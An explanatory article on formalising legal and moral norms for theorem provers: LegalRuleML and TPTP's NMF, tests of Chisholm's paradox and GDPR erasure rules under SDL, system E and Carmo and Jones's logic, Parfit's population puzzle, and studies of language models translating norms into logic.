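LegalRuleML uses XML, which puts labels around pieces of text. With h for "you go and help" and t for "you tell them you are coming", Chisholm's second sentence looks roughly like this:

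```
<lrml:PrescriptiveStatement key="rule2">
  <ruleml:Rule>
    <ruleml:if> h </ruleml:if>
    <ruleml:then>
      <lrml:Obligation> t </lrml:Obligation>
    </ruleml:then>
  </ruleml:Rule>
</lrml:PrescriptiveStatement>
```

In a real document, longer XML expressions would replace h and t. Prescriptive statements contain obligations, permissions and prohibitions. Constitutive statements define what counts as what, and factual statements record facts.

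LegalRuleML's labels don't settle what "obligation" means, because the format deliberately leaves the choice of logic open, though a document can name one. OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021) lists other things the format can record, including exceptions, who bears a duty, the period and jurisdiction in which a rule applies, and the passage of law it comes from. A rule can also have several legal interpretations, each with its own source.

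A person has to mark up the text by finding the rules and deciding where each condition begins and ends, so many of the hardest decisions come before step 1.

### Normative Meta Form

NMF is a small language inside TPTP's input format. Each line of a TPTP file gives a language, a name, a role and a formula. Chisholm's set takes four lines:

```
tff(rule1, axiom, {$$obligation} @ ($true, h)).
tff(rule2, axiom, {$$obligation} @ (h, t)).
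tff(rule3, axiom, {$$obligation} @ (~h, ~t)).
tff(fact1, axiom, ~h).
```

The file is written in `tff`, TPTP's typed first-order form. The role `axiom` marks an assumption, and `conjecture` would mark something to prove. The sign `~` means "not", and `@` applies an operator to the arguments in brackets. NMF puts the condition first, whereas O(q|p) puts it last. Rule 1 is unconditional, so its first argument is `$true`, which always holds. The TPTP standard defines the names that start with `$`, and individual tools define those that start with `$$`.

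Besides obligation, NMF has operators for permission, prohibition and constitutive rules. The first three can also name a bearer, as in `{$$obligation(bearer := alice)}`.

In step 1, Steen and Fuenmayor translate only a small part of LegalRuleML. They keep the name of each statement, which helps a reader trace a proof back to the law, and they copy legal references into annotations that don't affect the reasoning. They don't yet translate exceptions, the strengths that distinguish strict rules from defeasible ones, or suborder lists, which are LegalRuleML's version of the chains that state what to do after a violation.

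Losing an exception can make a sensible set of rules contradictory. In the earlier data protection example, a company had to erase unlawfully processed data, but a court order to preserve the data took priority. Without that priority, both rules apply to unlawfully processed data under a court order, and SDL derives the contradictory obligations Oe and O¬e. Whoever writes the file can avoid this by adding "and no court has ordered otherwise" to the first rule's condition, but the file then no longer follows the structure of the law, which LegalRuleML is designed to preserve.

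Steen and Fuenmayor concede that one could translate LegalRuleML directly into each deontic logic. They prefer an intermediate language because standard TPTP tools can check it, and because a single NMF file can generate test problems for many logics.

### Choosing a logic with one line

To choose a logic, the user adds one line to the NMF file:

```
tff(choice, logic, $$normative == [ $$logic == $$sdl ]).
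```

TPTP calls this a logic specification. Replacing `$$sdl` with `$$aqvistE` selects system E, and `$$carmoJones` selects Carmo and Jones's logic. The other four lines stay the same. The embedding tool then rewrites the operators as follows:

| NMF | Meaning | In SDL | In both dyadic logics |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{$$obligation} @ (p, q)` | q is obligatory given p | `p => {$box} @ (q)` | `{$$obl} @ (q, p)` |
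| `{$$permission} @ (p, q)` | q is permitted given p | `p => {$dia} @ (q)` | `~{$$obl} @ (~q, p)` |
| `{$$prohibition} @ (p, q)` | q is forbidden given p | `p => {$box} @ (~q)` | `{$$obl} @ (~q, p)` |
| `{$$constitutive} @ (p, q)` | p counts as q | `p => q` | `p => q` |

Here `=>` means the ordinary arrow, `{$box}` means O and `{$dia}` means P. In the dyadic logics, `{$$obl} @ (q, p)` means O(q|p), so the arguments change places.

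For SDL, Chisholm's set becomes:

```
tff(rule1, axiom, {$box} @ (h)).
tff(rule2, axiom, h => {$box} @ (t)).
tff(rule3, axiom, ~h => {$box} @ (~t)).
tff(fact1, axiom, ~h).
```

For system E it becomes:

```
tff(rule1, axiom, {$$obl} @ (h, $true)).
tff(rule2, axiom, {$$obl} @ (t, h)).
tff(rule3, axiom, {$$obl} @ (~t, ~h)).
tff(fact1, axiom, ~h).
```

Each file also gets a new logic specification. The SDL specification selects the modal system D, also called KD. The files for E and for Carmo and Jones differ only in the name of the system.

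Some rules that NMF can express can't be translated into every logic. The SDL translation gives each bearer a separate obligation operator, so axiom D applies to each person separately. Alice's duty to open a window therefore doesn't contradict Bob's duty to keep it shut. The dyadic translation doesn't support bearers.

Variables cause a similar problem. A duty to erase every unlawfully processed record is easy to write in NMF, where `!` means "for all":

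```
tff(erase, axiom, ! [X]: {$$obligation} @ (unlawful(X), erased(X))).
```

SDL can handle this rule because the embedding tool supports modal logic with quantifiers. The tool's versions of E and of Carmo and Jones's logic are propositional, so a user of either has to write a separate rule for each record. The SDL translation also assumes a constant domain, the assumption that made a building code apply to an unbuilt tower.

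### From the deontic logic to HOL

*An Extensible Logic Embedding Tool for Lightweight Non-Classical Reasoning* (Steen, 2022) describes the program that carries out step 3. The program reads the logic's name and settings from the file's logic specification, then applies the matching shallow embedding to the rest of the file. If the file has no logic specification, the program returns it unchanged.

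The output contains definitions like those in the Isabelle files. In TPTP's higher-order language, the definition of O looks like this, apart from the names of the variables:

```
thf(mbox_def, definition, mbox =
  (^ [P: mworld > $o, X: mworld]:
     ! [Y: mworld]: ((mrel @ X @ Y) => (P @ Y)))).
```

This is λx. ∀y. (A x y → p y), with `^` for λ and `mrel` for the accessibility relation A. Any prover that supports the language can take it as input.

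The proof that the prover returns is also in HOL. It refers to worlds and accessibility instead of duties, so a lawyer would need help to read it. *TPTP World Infrastructure for Non-classical Logics* (Steen and Sutcliffe, 2025) describes standard names for worlds, accessibility and the local world. Leo-III uses these names, which makes its proofs easier to follow, but the proofs are still in HOL rather than modal logic.

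### Why the SDL version came out inconsistent

Steen and Fuenmayor report that Leo-III proves the four SDL formulas inconsistent, and they call this unsurprising. But the translation puts O inside both conditionals, which makes it version 3 of Chisholm's set, and version 3 is consistent in SDL. Its flaw is that the second sentence follows from the fourth. In their own survey of the possible formalisations, Steen and Fuenmayor call only version 1 inconsistent.

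The difference comes from the role of the last line. According to TPTP's *The Non-classical Logics*, assumptions with the role `hypothesis` are local by default, and those with the role `axiom` are global. The line `tff(fact1, axiom, ~h)` therefore means that you stay at home in every possible world. But axiom D guarantees that there is an acceptable world, and rule 1 requires that you go in that world. As in the borrowed car example, a breach entered globally contradicts the duty it violates.

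Leo-III's answer is correct for its input file. But the contradiction doesn't depend on rules 2 and 3, so the result has nothing to do with contrary-to-duty obligations. A compliance checker built this way could never report an ordinary breach, because it could prove any statement once somebody broke a rule.

A few months earlier, *Automated Reasoning in Non-classical Logics in the TPTP World* (Steen, Fuenmayor and three co-authors, 2022) had treated a similar case differently. It describes a committee with four members and a rule that the number of members must be odd. ThePAPER enters the committee's size as a `hypothesis`, and one of its characters correctly explains that in SDL the committee is breaking the rule without any contradiction. This works only if "the number of members" can refer to different numbers in different worlds. If it refers to four in every world, the rule requires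 four to be odd, and Leo-III finds a contradiction.

### How the dyadic logics read the fact

The dyadic files give the fact the same role. Steen explains the difference between `axiom` and `hypothesis` only for modal logics, but one of the examples in the paper shows how the tool treats an axiom in system E. The example consists of Chisholm's four sentences, with the fact as an axiom, and this conjecture:

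```
tff(c, conjecture, {$$obl} @ (~t, $true)).
```

The conjecture is O¬t, the unconditional duty not to tell the neighbours. Steen reports that Leo-III and similar provers confirm it.

If the fact were local, O¬t would not follow, because E doesn't have factual detachment. The earlier four-world model for Chisholm's set is a countermodel. If the fact is global, you don't go in any world, so O(¬t|¬h) is equivalent to O(¬t|⊤) and O¬t follows. If the embedding is correct, the tool must therefore treat the fact as global.

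Worse, this reading makes everything unconditionally obligatory. Rule 1 requires that you go in every best world, but you don't go in any world, so there is no best world. The data protection rules had the same consequence in E once the breach was settled.

The provers could therefore also confirm that you ought to tell the neighbours, that you ought to go, or that you ought to kill them. Steen writes that the duty not to tell them "can consistently be inferred", which is true because the premises have a model. E, as Benzmüller and colleagues embedded it, doesn't require a best world, so all four lines are satisfied by a single world where you stay at home and which isn't at least as good as itself.

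To test for this problem, one can add a conjecture unrelated to the rules, such as `{$$obl} @ (k, $true)`, where k appears nowhere else in the file. If a prover proves it, then its proofs of duties in the other questions don't show that the rules impose those duties. A consistency check wouldn't detect the problem.

Carmo and Jones's logic has no such escape. In the version that Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2018) embedded in HOL, the impossible proposition is never obligatory. A global fact that you don't go makes going impossible, while rule 1 makes it obligatory, so the two lines contradict each other. Steen's example covers only E, so it doesn't prove that the tool reads axioms globally in Carmo and Jones's logic as well. If it does, the results for the three logics are:

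| Logic | If the fact is global | If the fact is local |
|---|---|---|
| SDL, as translated | Contradictory | Consistent |
| System E | Consistent, but everything is obligatory | Consistent |
| Carmo and Jones | Contradictory | Consistent |

With a global fact, SDL and Carmo and Jones's logic are both inconsistent, and E is consistent only because it makes everything obligatory. All three logics are consistent with a local fact. Neither column therefore shows the contrast that Steen and Fuenmayor report between SDL and the two dyadic logics.

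### Running the example with a local fact

The repair for SDL changes one word:

```
tff(fact1, hypothesis, ~h).
```

In HOL the fact is now ¬(h aw), where aw is the actual world. The rules are still global, and three worlds are enough to satisfy everything:

| World | Do you go? | Do you tell them? | Acceptable worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | no | no | 2 |
| 2 | yes | no | 3 |
| 3 | yes | yes | 3 |

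Rule 1 holds because you go in worlds 2 and 3, the only acceptable ones. Rule 3 applies at world 1 and requires that you don't tell the neighbours in world 2. Rule 2 applies at worlds 2 and 3 and requires that you tell them in world 3. The model needs at least three worlds because you stay at home in the actual world, go without telling in a world acceptable from it, and go and tell in a world acceptable from that one.

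The corrected file has a model, so no sound prover can derive a contradiction from it. A model finder could establish automatically that such a model exists. Leo-III is a poor choice for this because it refuted none of the 25 invalid propositional problems in Steen and Sutcliffe's tests.

The model also shows that consistency doesn't make SDL a good logic for these rules. Under SDL, you still have a duty to turn up unannounced, because the only world that counts as acceptable from the actual one is world 2, where you violate rule 2.

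After the repair, O¬t no longer follows from Steen's example in E, but Ot does, and Ot is the wrong advice for someone who has decided to stay at home. Carmo and Jones's operator for actual obligations can yield the right result once it is settled that the person isn't going, but NMF's translation doesn't use that operator.

Users who aren't sure how a tool treats the role `hypothesis` in a dyadic logic can remove the fact from the assumptions and put it into the conjecture:

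```
tff(c, conjecture, ~h => {$$obl} @ (~t, $true)).
```

This tests whether O¬t holds at every world where you don't go. Worlds where you do go can still exist, so the fact that you don't go is a local assumption.

The mistake is in step 1, where the translation gives every factual statement the role `axiom`. NMF is meant to leave the logic open, but this role affects the result before anyone has chosen a logic. The mistake is easy to overlook because classical logic, TPTP's original subject, has no other worlds, so the two roles have the same effect there.

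Changing the role of every factual statement to `hypothesis` would cause a different problem, because some facts, such as the driving time to your friend's house, have to hold in the acceptable worlds too. Somebody therefore has to separate the facts that describe the case from those that hold whatever anyone does.

### The scope of O in the SDL translation

The translation into SDL gives every rule narrow scope, so O applies only to the second half of the conditional. Under wide scope, O would apply to the whole conditional, as in O(h → t). Steen and Fuenmayor say they chose narrow scope for simplicity and plan to let users choose the scope of each norm.

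Narrow scope is a reasonable default for checking what somebody ought to do now, because the duty follows by modus ponens once the rule's condition is a fact. If a library enters "if the book is late, the reader ought to pay" and "the book is late", the prover can derive the reader's duty to pay, which it could not do if the rule had wide scope.

It works less well for planning. Suppose you haven't yet decided whether to go, so the file contains Chisholm's three rules and no fact about whether you do. You ought to go, and if you go you ought to tell the neighbours, but SDL doesn't derive Ot. In the model above, Ot is false at world 1 although all three rules hold there. The prover can only derive that either you ought to tell them or you ought not to, depending on whether you go.

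Questions about alternatives also get unhelpful answers. If the file contains the local fact that you don't go, and you ask what you would have to do if you did, a prover will confirm both `h => {$box} @ (t)` and `h => {$box} @ (~t)`, because each follows from that fact alone.

Choosing the scope for each norm would help with planning, but it can also bring back Chisholm's original contradiction. If someone gives rule 2 wide scope, the line becomes:

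```
tff(rule2, axiom, {$box} @ (h => t)).
```

Rule 3 still has narrow scope, so this is version 1 of the set, which is inconsistent in SDL. A demonstration of Chisholm's puzzle should use this file with the fact as a `hypothesis`, so that the contradiction comes from the interaction of the rules.

A long law also has too many possible combinations of scopes to try them all. Thirty conditional rules with two possible scopes each give more than a billion versions. Whoever writes the file would need a principle for assigning scope, and the wording of a statute may not supply one. The dyadic logics avoid this choice because O(q|p) has a separate place for the condition.

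### What the standard supports now

TPTP has officially supported non-classical logics since version 9.0.0. The format has changed since 2022, so older files need some editing. The properties that Steen and Fuenmayor's SDL file calls `$quantification` and `$constants` are now `$domains` and `$designation`, and there is a new property, `$terms`. A current specification for SDL might be:

```
tff(spec, logic, $modal == [ $modalities == $modal_system_D,
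  $domains == $constant, $designation == $rigid, $terms == $local ]).
```

Steen and Sutcliffe explain that the standard has no default values for these properties, so leaving one out is an error. They consider this safer than letting users rely on defaults they may have misunderstood. The roles still have defaults, and one of these caused the problem with Chisholm's set. Users can override them by writing the choice into the role, as in `axiom-local` in Steen and Sutcliffe's paper or `axiom-$local` in TPTP's online documentation. Using `hypothesis` avoids having to know which spelling a tool accepts.

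Each input file must contain exactly one logic specification. To run the same formulas under several modal logics, Steen, Fuenmayor and colleagues proposed generator files, which contain several specifications and the expected result for each. A TPTP program then expands each generator file into separate problems. An expected result of "consistent" for version 3 of Chisholm's set would have exposed the misread fact immediately.

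The TPTP standard supports deontic logic only as modal logic. It provides operators called `{$obligatory}`, `{$permissible}` and `{$forbidden}`, but the first two are just other names for the box and diamond. It defines no dyadic operator. All the non-classical problems in version 9.1.0 of the library are ordinary modal problems, so developers can't use them to test a dyadic logic.

Support for dyadic logics therefore still depends on the embedding tool, which Steen and Sutcliffe now call ATFLET. It can translate some problems into first-order logic as well as HOL, so more provers can be used. In November 2024 the tool's project page, leoprover's *logic-embedding*, listed NMF as an input format with the same three target logics as in 2022. Input/output logic, which Steen and Fuenmayor had planned to add, was not listed. The page's example about helping the neighbours still had the fact as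 an axiom.

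## The same rules run under different logics

Researchers can run the same rules under several deontic logics in one proof assistant and compare the results. Published comparisons cover data protection rules, a puzzle about the value of different populations, and ethical explanations that language models translated into formulas.

### Unlawfully processed data in SDL

Benzmüller and colleagues tested SDL on a case under the European Union's data protection regulation. A company holds data about a customer called Peter. The case has three rules and one fact:

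1. The company must process personal data lawfully.
2. If it has processed them unlawfully, it must erase them.
3. If it has processed them lawfully, it must keep them.
4. It has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

The first two rules come from the Regulation. The third comes from elsewhere, for instance an agreement with the customer.

The Isabelle file also contains a second person, Mary, who has nothing to do with the case. Let l stand for "the company processes Peter's data lawfully" and e for "the company erases Peter's data". For Peter's data, the file amounts to Ol, ¬l → Oe, O(l → ¬e) and the local fact ¬l. These formulas have the same form as version 1 of Chisholm's set, because O applies to the whole conditional in the third rule but only to the consequent in the second.

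Nitpick found no model, and the provers proved all four conjectures in the file. Besides the facts that bring Peter's data under the Regulation, the proofs used these assumptions:

| Conjecture | Assumptions in the proof |
|---|---|
| The company must erase the data | Rule 2 and the breach |
| The company must keep the data | Rules 1 and 3 |
| Falsum (a contradiction) | All three rules, the breach and axiom D |
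| Somebody must kill Mary | All three rules and the breach |

The company must erase the data because it has broken rule 1, and must keep them because it ought to have obeyed rule 1. The proofs of these first two duties don't rely on the contradiction, which follows from the duties by axiom D.

The proof about Mary doesn't use D. It is a case of deontic explosion, which happens even in the weaker logic K. If someone dropped D after seeing the proof of falsum, the file would be consistent, but killing Mary would still be a duty.

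A change of scope works better. If we write the third rule as l → O¬e, SDL has a model with three worlds:

- In the actual world, the company has processed the data unlawfully.
- In the only world acceptable from there, it processes them lawfully and erases them.
- In the only world acceptable from that one, it processes them lawfully and keeps them.

Mary can be alive in all three. SDL now yields the duty to erase but neither the duty to keep nor the duty to kill, so it gives the desired answer to every query in the file. It still has its usual faults. For example, in the acceptable world, the company erases lawfully processed data, which the third rule forbids. But the dramatic failure depends on where one O is placed, as well as on the choice of logic.

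### The same case in system E

For system E, Benzmüller and colleagues rewrote the rules as conditional obligations, so the experiment changes both the logic and the formulas. For Peter's data, the rules amount to Ol, O(e|¬l) and O(¬e|l), again with the local fact ¬l.

This time Nitpick found a model, so falsum can't be derived, and Sledgehammer timed out trying to derive it. Nitpick also found a countermodel to the duty to kill Mary. Consistency alone wouldn't rule out that duty, because E makes everything unconditionally obligatory when there is no best world. The countermodel must contain a best world where nobody kills Mary, so the rules and the breach don't make everything obligatory.

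The file for SDL tests whether the company must erase the data or keep them, but the file for E doesn't. The three rules are the same as in Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent's example, so deontic detachment again gives O¬e, an unconditional duty to keep the data. The duty to erase them, Oe, does not follow. In one countermodel, the best worlds are those where the company processes the data lawfully and keeps them, the second best are those where it processes them unlawfully and erases them, and all others rank last. All three rules are true in this model, and Oe is false even if the company processes the data unlawfully in the actual world.

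A compliance officer who asked about unconditional duties would therefore be told that the company must keep data that the Regulation requires it to erase. This happens because E lacks factual detachment. The correct advice is available only as O(e|¬l), a rule that somebody has already entered by hand. Benzmüller and colleagues conclude that a machine can reason about norm violation while it is running. Their results for E support a narrower claim, that a violation doesn't make the file inconsistent or create a duty to kill Mary.

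### The same case in Carmo and Jones's logic

In 2018 Benzmüller and colleagues produced the first theorem prover for Carmo and Jones's logic, but left open whether it was ready for practical use. Benzmüller and Parent soon tried it on a simpler version of the data protection case, without quantifiers and with the company's boss in place of Mary. They first ran the file under SDL, which failed in the same way as before. Then they changed only the line that imports the logic and ran the file again.

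Carmo and Jones's logic gave the desired results. Nitpick found a model of the rules and the breach. The provers derived the duty to erase the data, and Nitpick found countermodels to the duty to keep the data and the duty to kill the boss.

They depend, however, on what Nitpick was free to leave out of its models. The second rule in this file is ¬l → Oe, with an ordinary arrow. The unconditional Oe means O(e|⊤) here, so the breach makes erasure obligatory in the context of all worlds. Now add the assumption that the company could have processed the data lawfully and kept them. By the conditions on ob described earlier, the duty to keep follows after all:

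- Ol and O(l → ¬e) combine into O(l ∧ ¬e), because l ∧ ¬e is possible.
- Narrow the context to the worlds where the company either erases the data or processes them lawfully and keeps them. The duty l ∧ ¬e remains in force there.
- In this narrower context, l ∧ ¬e and ¬e agree, so by relevance ¬e is obligatory.
- Widening to all worlds gives O¬e.

The last three steps let us weaken any obligation to something it implies, as inheritance does in SDL. Let k stand for "somebody kills the boss", and assume that k is possible while the company keeps the data. Then we can weaken Oe to O(e ∨ k), combine that with O¬e to get O(k ∧ ¬e), and weaken the result to Ok, so it is again obligatory that somebody kills the boss.

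Nitpick's countermodels have to exclude some of these possibilities. One countermodel that works for both queries has two worlds, one where the processing is lawful and one where it is unlawful. In both worlds, the company erases the data and nobody kills the boss. Whatever is possible in a context counts as obligatory there. The countermodel is correct, but its obligations aren't a sensible reading of the rules.

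| Question | SDL | System E | Carmo and Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the rules and the breach consistent? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must the company erase the data? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must it keep them? | Yes | Yes | Only if lawful processing and keeping are possible together |
| Must somebody kill Mary or the boss? | Yes | No | Only if that is also possible while the company keeps the data |

The column for Carmo and Jones describes the 2018 file. "No" in the second and fourth rows means that the duty does not follow.

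Anyone testing a set of rules should therefore list the possible combinations of actions and add them as assumptions. Each combination takes one line in Isabelle, and the assumptions prevent a model finder from making a troublesome action impossible.

### Ranking three populations

Parent and Benzmüller used Derek Parfit's puzzle about populations to vary two parts of a logic separately, namely the properties of the betterness relation and the definition of "best". Everybody in population A has a very good life. Population A+ adds people whose lives are less good but still worth living. Population B is the same size as A+, and everyone in it is equally well off, at a level slightly above the average in A+ but below that in A. Three judgements seem plausible:

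- A is better than B.
- A+ is at least as good as A, because adding people with worthwhile lives doesn't make a population worse.
- B is better than A+, because it has a higher average and more equality.

If someone gives up the first judgement and ranks B above A, the same reasoning applies to B and a still larger population. If they repeat it enough times, they must rank an enormous population of people with lives barely worth living above A. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

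System E has no symbol for "better", so Parent and Benzmüller define it using permission and obligation. "A+ is at least as good as A" becomes P(A+|A ∨ A+), meaning that A+ is permitted in a choice between the two. "A is better than B" becomes P(A|A ∨ B) ∧ O(¬B|A ∨ B), meaning that A is permitted and B is forbidden in a choice between the two. Unlike the betterness relation, which compares worlds, these formulas compare populations.

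They then asked Isabelle whether the three judgements are consistent. The answers depend on the ranking of worlds and on whether O refers to optimal worlds, to maximal worlds or to David Lewis's rule, which doesn't require a best world:

| Assumption about the ranking | Optimal worlds | Maximal worlds | Lewis's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Transitive and total | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
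| Transitive | Inconsistent | Inconsistent if there are finitely many worlds | Inconsistent |
| Interval order | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Quasi-transitive | Consistent | Inconsistent if there are finitely many worlds | Consistent |
| Acyclic | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |

An acyclic ranking has no cycles in which each world is strictly better than the next. In a quasi-transitive ranking, "strictly better" is transitive but "equally good" need not be. An interval order is a total ranking that allows for differences too small to notice.

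Under acyclicity, the three judgements can all be true with one world for each population. Let the A-world be better than the B-world, the B-world better than the A+-world, and the A+-world exactly as good as the A-world. The last step is a tie, so there is no cycle of strict betterness.

Quasi-transitivity rules out this model, because the first two comparisons would make the A-world strictly better than the A+-world. With optimal worlds, Nitpick found a four-world model instead. Any finite model of this kind must contain two incomparable worlds, since optimal and maximal worlds coincide when every pair is comparable, and the judgements are inconsistent for maximal worlds. Someone who thinks all outcomes are comparable therefore can't avoid the inconsistency this way.

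### An infinite series of better worlds

With maximal worlds, a transitive ranking rules out every finite model but not every infinite one. Parent and Benzmüller's proof builds a chain of worlds:

- By the second judgement, there is an A+-world that no A-world is better than.
- By the third, A+ is forbidden in a choice between A+ and B, so some world in that choice is better than this one. It can't be an A+-world or an A-world, so it is a B-world.
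- By the first, B is forbidden in a choice between A and B, so some A-world or B-world is better still. By transitivity, it is also better than the A+-world we started with, so it can't be an A-world. It must be another B-world.
- The previous step applies to this new B-world too, and so on without end.

Sledgehammer proved the inconsistency automatically for models with up to seven worlds, but the tools ran out of time on larger ones. Parent and Benzmüller had to prove the general result by hand. Nitpick, which searches only finite models, couldn't have found an infinite one. A user who relied on the tools alone might conclude that the judgements were simply inconsistent.

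The infinite models are an unattractive solution to the puzzle. Under the rule for maximal worlds, if the worlds that satisfy a condition keep getting better without end, everything is obligatory under that condition. Parent and Benzmüller call the solution questionable for this reason.

They present the weaker forms of transitivity as a less extreme alternative to the philosopher Larry Temkin's proposal to give up the transitivity of "better than". The weaker forms are less extreme for the ranking of worlds. For populations, though, the three judgements imply that A is better than B and B is better than A+, but that A is not better than A+. Anyone who accepts all three has therefore given up transitivity for populations, whatever properties the ranking of worlds has.

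Acyclicity still guarantees that any finite set of options includes at least one with no better alternative. In the three-world model that option is A, since B is worse than A and A+ is worse than B. A person who has to choose therefore gets an answer, which a full cycle would not provide. Parent and Benzmüller leave it to philosophers to decide whether this makes the repugnant conclusion more or less persuasive.

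### Language models and ethical explanations

Logicians wrote the formulas in the experiments on data protection and populations. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (January 2026), Farjami, Redondi and Valentino had language models write them. NLI is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one piece of text follows from another.

Each case in their dataset has a premise, a hypothesis and an explanation of why the hypothesis follows. In one case, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple treatment that would save their life. The premise also includes the claims that you should respect people's autonomy and that promoting their wellbeing is good. The hypothesis is that you ought to give the treatment. According to the explanation, the refusal would normally be a reason not to treat, but the patient isn't competent to make an autonomous decision, so only the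 reason to treat remains.

The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model translates the texts into first-order logic, KD (which is SDL), system E or Carmo and Jones's logic.
2. A program checks that Isabelle can read the result and that the premise and explanation don't contradict each other.
3. Isabelle tries to prove the hypothesis from the premise and explanation.
4. If it fails, the language model receives the failed proof step and revises the explanation.

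The model gets up to three rounds of revision. The dataset, called BENR, contains 103 cases:

| Type of reasoning | Cases | Example of what a case requires |
|---|---|---|
| Classical logic | 5 | Applying ordinary rules of inference |
| Common sense | 10 | Noticing that two expressions mean the same |
| Default reasoning | 17 | Assuming that things are as they usually are |
| Modalities | 24 | Moving from "obligatory" to "permitted" |
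| Bioethics | 47 | Weighing a patient's refusal against a benefit |

The bioethical cases include 13 about euthanasia, which are meant to be as complicated as real decisions.

Farjami, Redondi and Valentino tested GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model. GPT-4o with KD performed best, reaching a valid explanation in 80 of 103 cases (77.67%). KD also needed the fewest rounds of revision. Both models did badly with first-order logic, which also took the longest to run. Carmo and Jones's logic had the shortest average running time, counting only successful cases.

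Syntax errors were more common with Carmo and Jones's logic and with E, particularly in default reasoning, modalities and bioethics. First-order logic produced fewer syntax errors but validated fewer explanations. The ranking also varied by subject, with first-order logic doing best on common sense and the deontic logics doing better on default reasoning, modalities and bioethics.

### What the score for KD measures

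A success in this study means that Isabelle found a proof, not that the moral verdict is correct. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino say they make no claim about how anyone should judge the cases. The language model can also add whatever premise the proof lacks. For the feverish patient, its revision for KD included a sentence saying that you ought to treat the patient if saving their life matters most and the reason against treatment no longer applies, which comes close to assuming the hypothesis. Someone who thought the refusal should stand could add an equally convenient premise for the other side, and Isabelle would accept that proof too.

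A simple control would be to rerun every case with the opposite hypothesis. If the procedure often validated both hypotheses, the success rate would mainly measure how well a language model can supply missing premises.

KD got the best score even though it has the best-known paradoxes. One likely reason is that it has a single operator that applies to a single formula, so a language model has fewer opportunities to make mistakes than with O(q|p) or the several operators of Carmo and Jones. Deontic logics also have an advantage over first-order logic in the modal cases. In KD, "obligatory" implies "permitted" by axiom D, while in first-order logic somebody has to add this as a separate assumption.

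The dataset also largely avoids the situations in which SDL fails. It has groups of cases for conflicting reasons and for reasons that don't apply, but none for contrary-to-duty obligations. In some modal cases, factual detachment counts as a correct inference, but E supports it only if the fact holds in every world.

Another limitation of the KD file is that it defines only global validity, so any fact the model enters holds in every world, including the acceptable ones. A fact p then lets us derive Oq from either p → Oq or O(p → q), so it doesn't matter where the model puts O. This probably makes proofs easier to find. But a premise that somebody has broken a duty would contradict the duty, as in Steen and Fuenmayor's file for Chisholm's sentences, and the case would fail the consistency check. A high score for KD on BENR is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle violations of real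 rules.

The case of the feverish patient shows that an overall ranking can hide important differences, because only Carmo and Jones's logic led to a valid explanation of it. With first-order logic, the language model treated "is a reason for" as an ordinary predicate, and with KD it treated the whole of "the benefit is a reason to treat" as an unanalysed statement. Neither version connected having a reason with having a duty. With E, the model first wrote a conditional obligation, then replaced it with an unanalysed statement during revision. With Carmo and Jones's logic, it represented both reasons as conditional obligations and added a rule that treatment takes precedence when a refusal isn't autonomous. Together these implied a duty to treat. The proof has a clear structure, but it depends on the added rule, and whether that rule is right is the moral question at issue.

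### Newer attempts to translate norms automatically

The error rates in this study are out of date, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models are far more capable. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, the user chooses the logic. A related project, *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (Xu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), goes further towards automating that choice by combining different logical solvers as a problem requires.

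*PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, August 2026) takes its rules from the policies of the Asian Institute of Technology, a university in Thailand. The program found 443 rules in 1,663 sentences and classified each as an obligation, permission or prohibition. It then translated each rule into first-order logic with deontic operators and turned the result into an automatic check on the university's data. It assigned the right type to 86.9% of the rules and produced a well-formed formula for 79.2%. Most of the failures involved long or compound sentences.

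The most common errors involved permissions. The program labelled 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations, partly because "may" can express either permission or uncertainty. It did much worse on lease contracts, where it identified almost no permissions. Leases often use "shall be entitled to" to give tenants rights, and the program treated "shall" as a sign of obligation. A theorem prover can't correct such mistakes. If somebody enters a right to sublet as a duty to sublet, the prover will correctly derive that a tenant who doesn't sublet is in breach.

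Kaewsawee and colleagues used Mistral 7B, a small model that runs on an ordinary gaming computer. Two of the three other small models they tried on a sample of 50 sentences scored slightly higher, but the sample was too small to tell whether they were better. A simple statistical classifier trained on the university's own rules reached 90.3%, but unlike the language model, it needed labelled examples.

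Predicate names caused another problem. When the program translated 15 rules from the data protection regulation without a fixed vocabulary, only one of its property names matched the standard vocabulary for data privacy. With a list of permitted names, 11 matched. Consistent names matter because a prover treats "transfers data" and "data transfer" as unrelated unless somebody states that they mean the same thing.

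PolicyKG uses SDL's axioms. Kaewsawee and colleagues know about SDL's paradoxes but don't try to solve them. When a rule has an exception, such as a registrar's power to waive a requirement, the program records that one rule overrides another and leaves the reasoning to a later tool. They found 12 of these overrides. Their audit found no rule that needed quantification over predicates or sets. This suggests that first-order formulas are enough for the university's rules, but HOL may still be useful for defining the deontic logic that interprets them.

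*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) uses a language model to translate traffic rules into the programming language Prolog. Before writing code, the model describes the implied situation in plain words, for example that a line marking makes it illegal to cross into the oncoming lane. The code then labels actions with predicates for obligation, prohibition and permission. These predicates have no built-in logic, so a programmer has to add even the rule that obligatory actions are permitted.

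Many legal texts have nested exceptions. *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026) tests whether language models can identify which condition each exception belongs to. It trains models on Chinese statutes and tests them on 266 English provisions from American tax law, the European data protection regulation and corporate policies.

### When translators disagree

A translation can be consistent and well-formed but still legally wrong. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) tried to catch such errors by dividing the work between AI agents and human reviewers. One agent wrote a scenario, a rule with its exceptions, and a list of facts. Four others checked whether the scenario was realistic and whether the format, logic and law were correct. People then reviewed the drafts that scored well enough.

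The method worked best for rules with explicit conditions. It had trouble with absolute rights, narrow exceptions, violations by omission, and the difference between having a right and following the procedure for exercising it. Nguyen and colleagues trace the failures mainly to the choice of what to represent, and only rarely to errors of logic. For example, a formula may make a customer's right depend on a procedural step when the law grants the right regardless. Running this formula under three deontic logics would produce three results about a rule that differs from the law.

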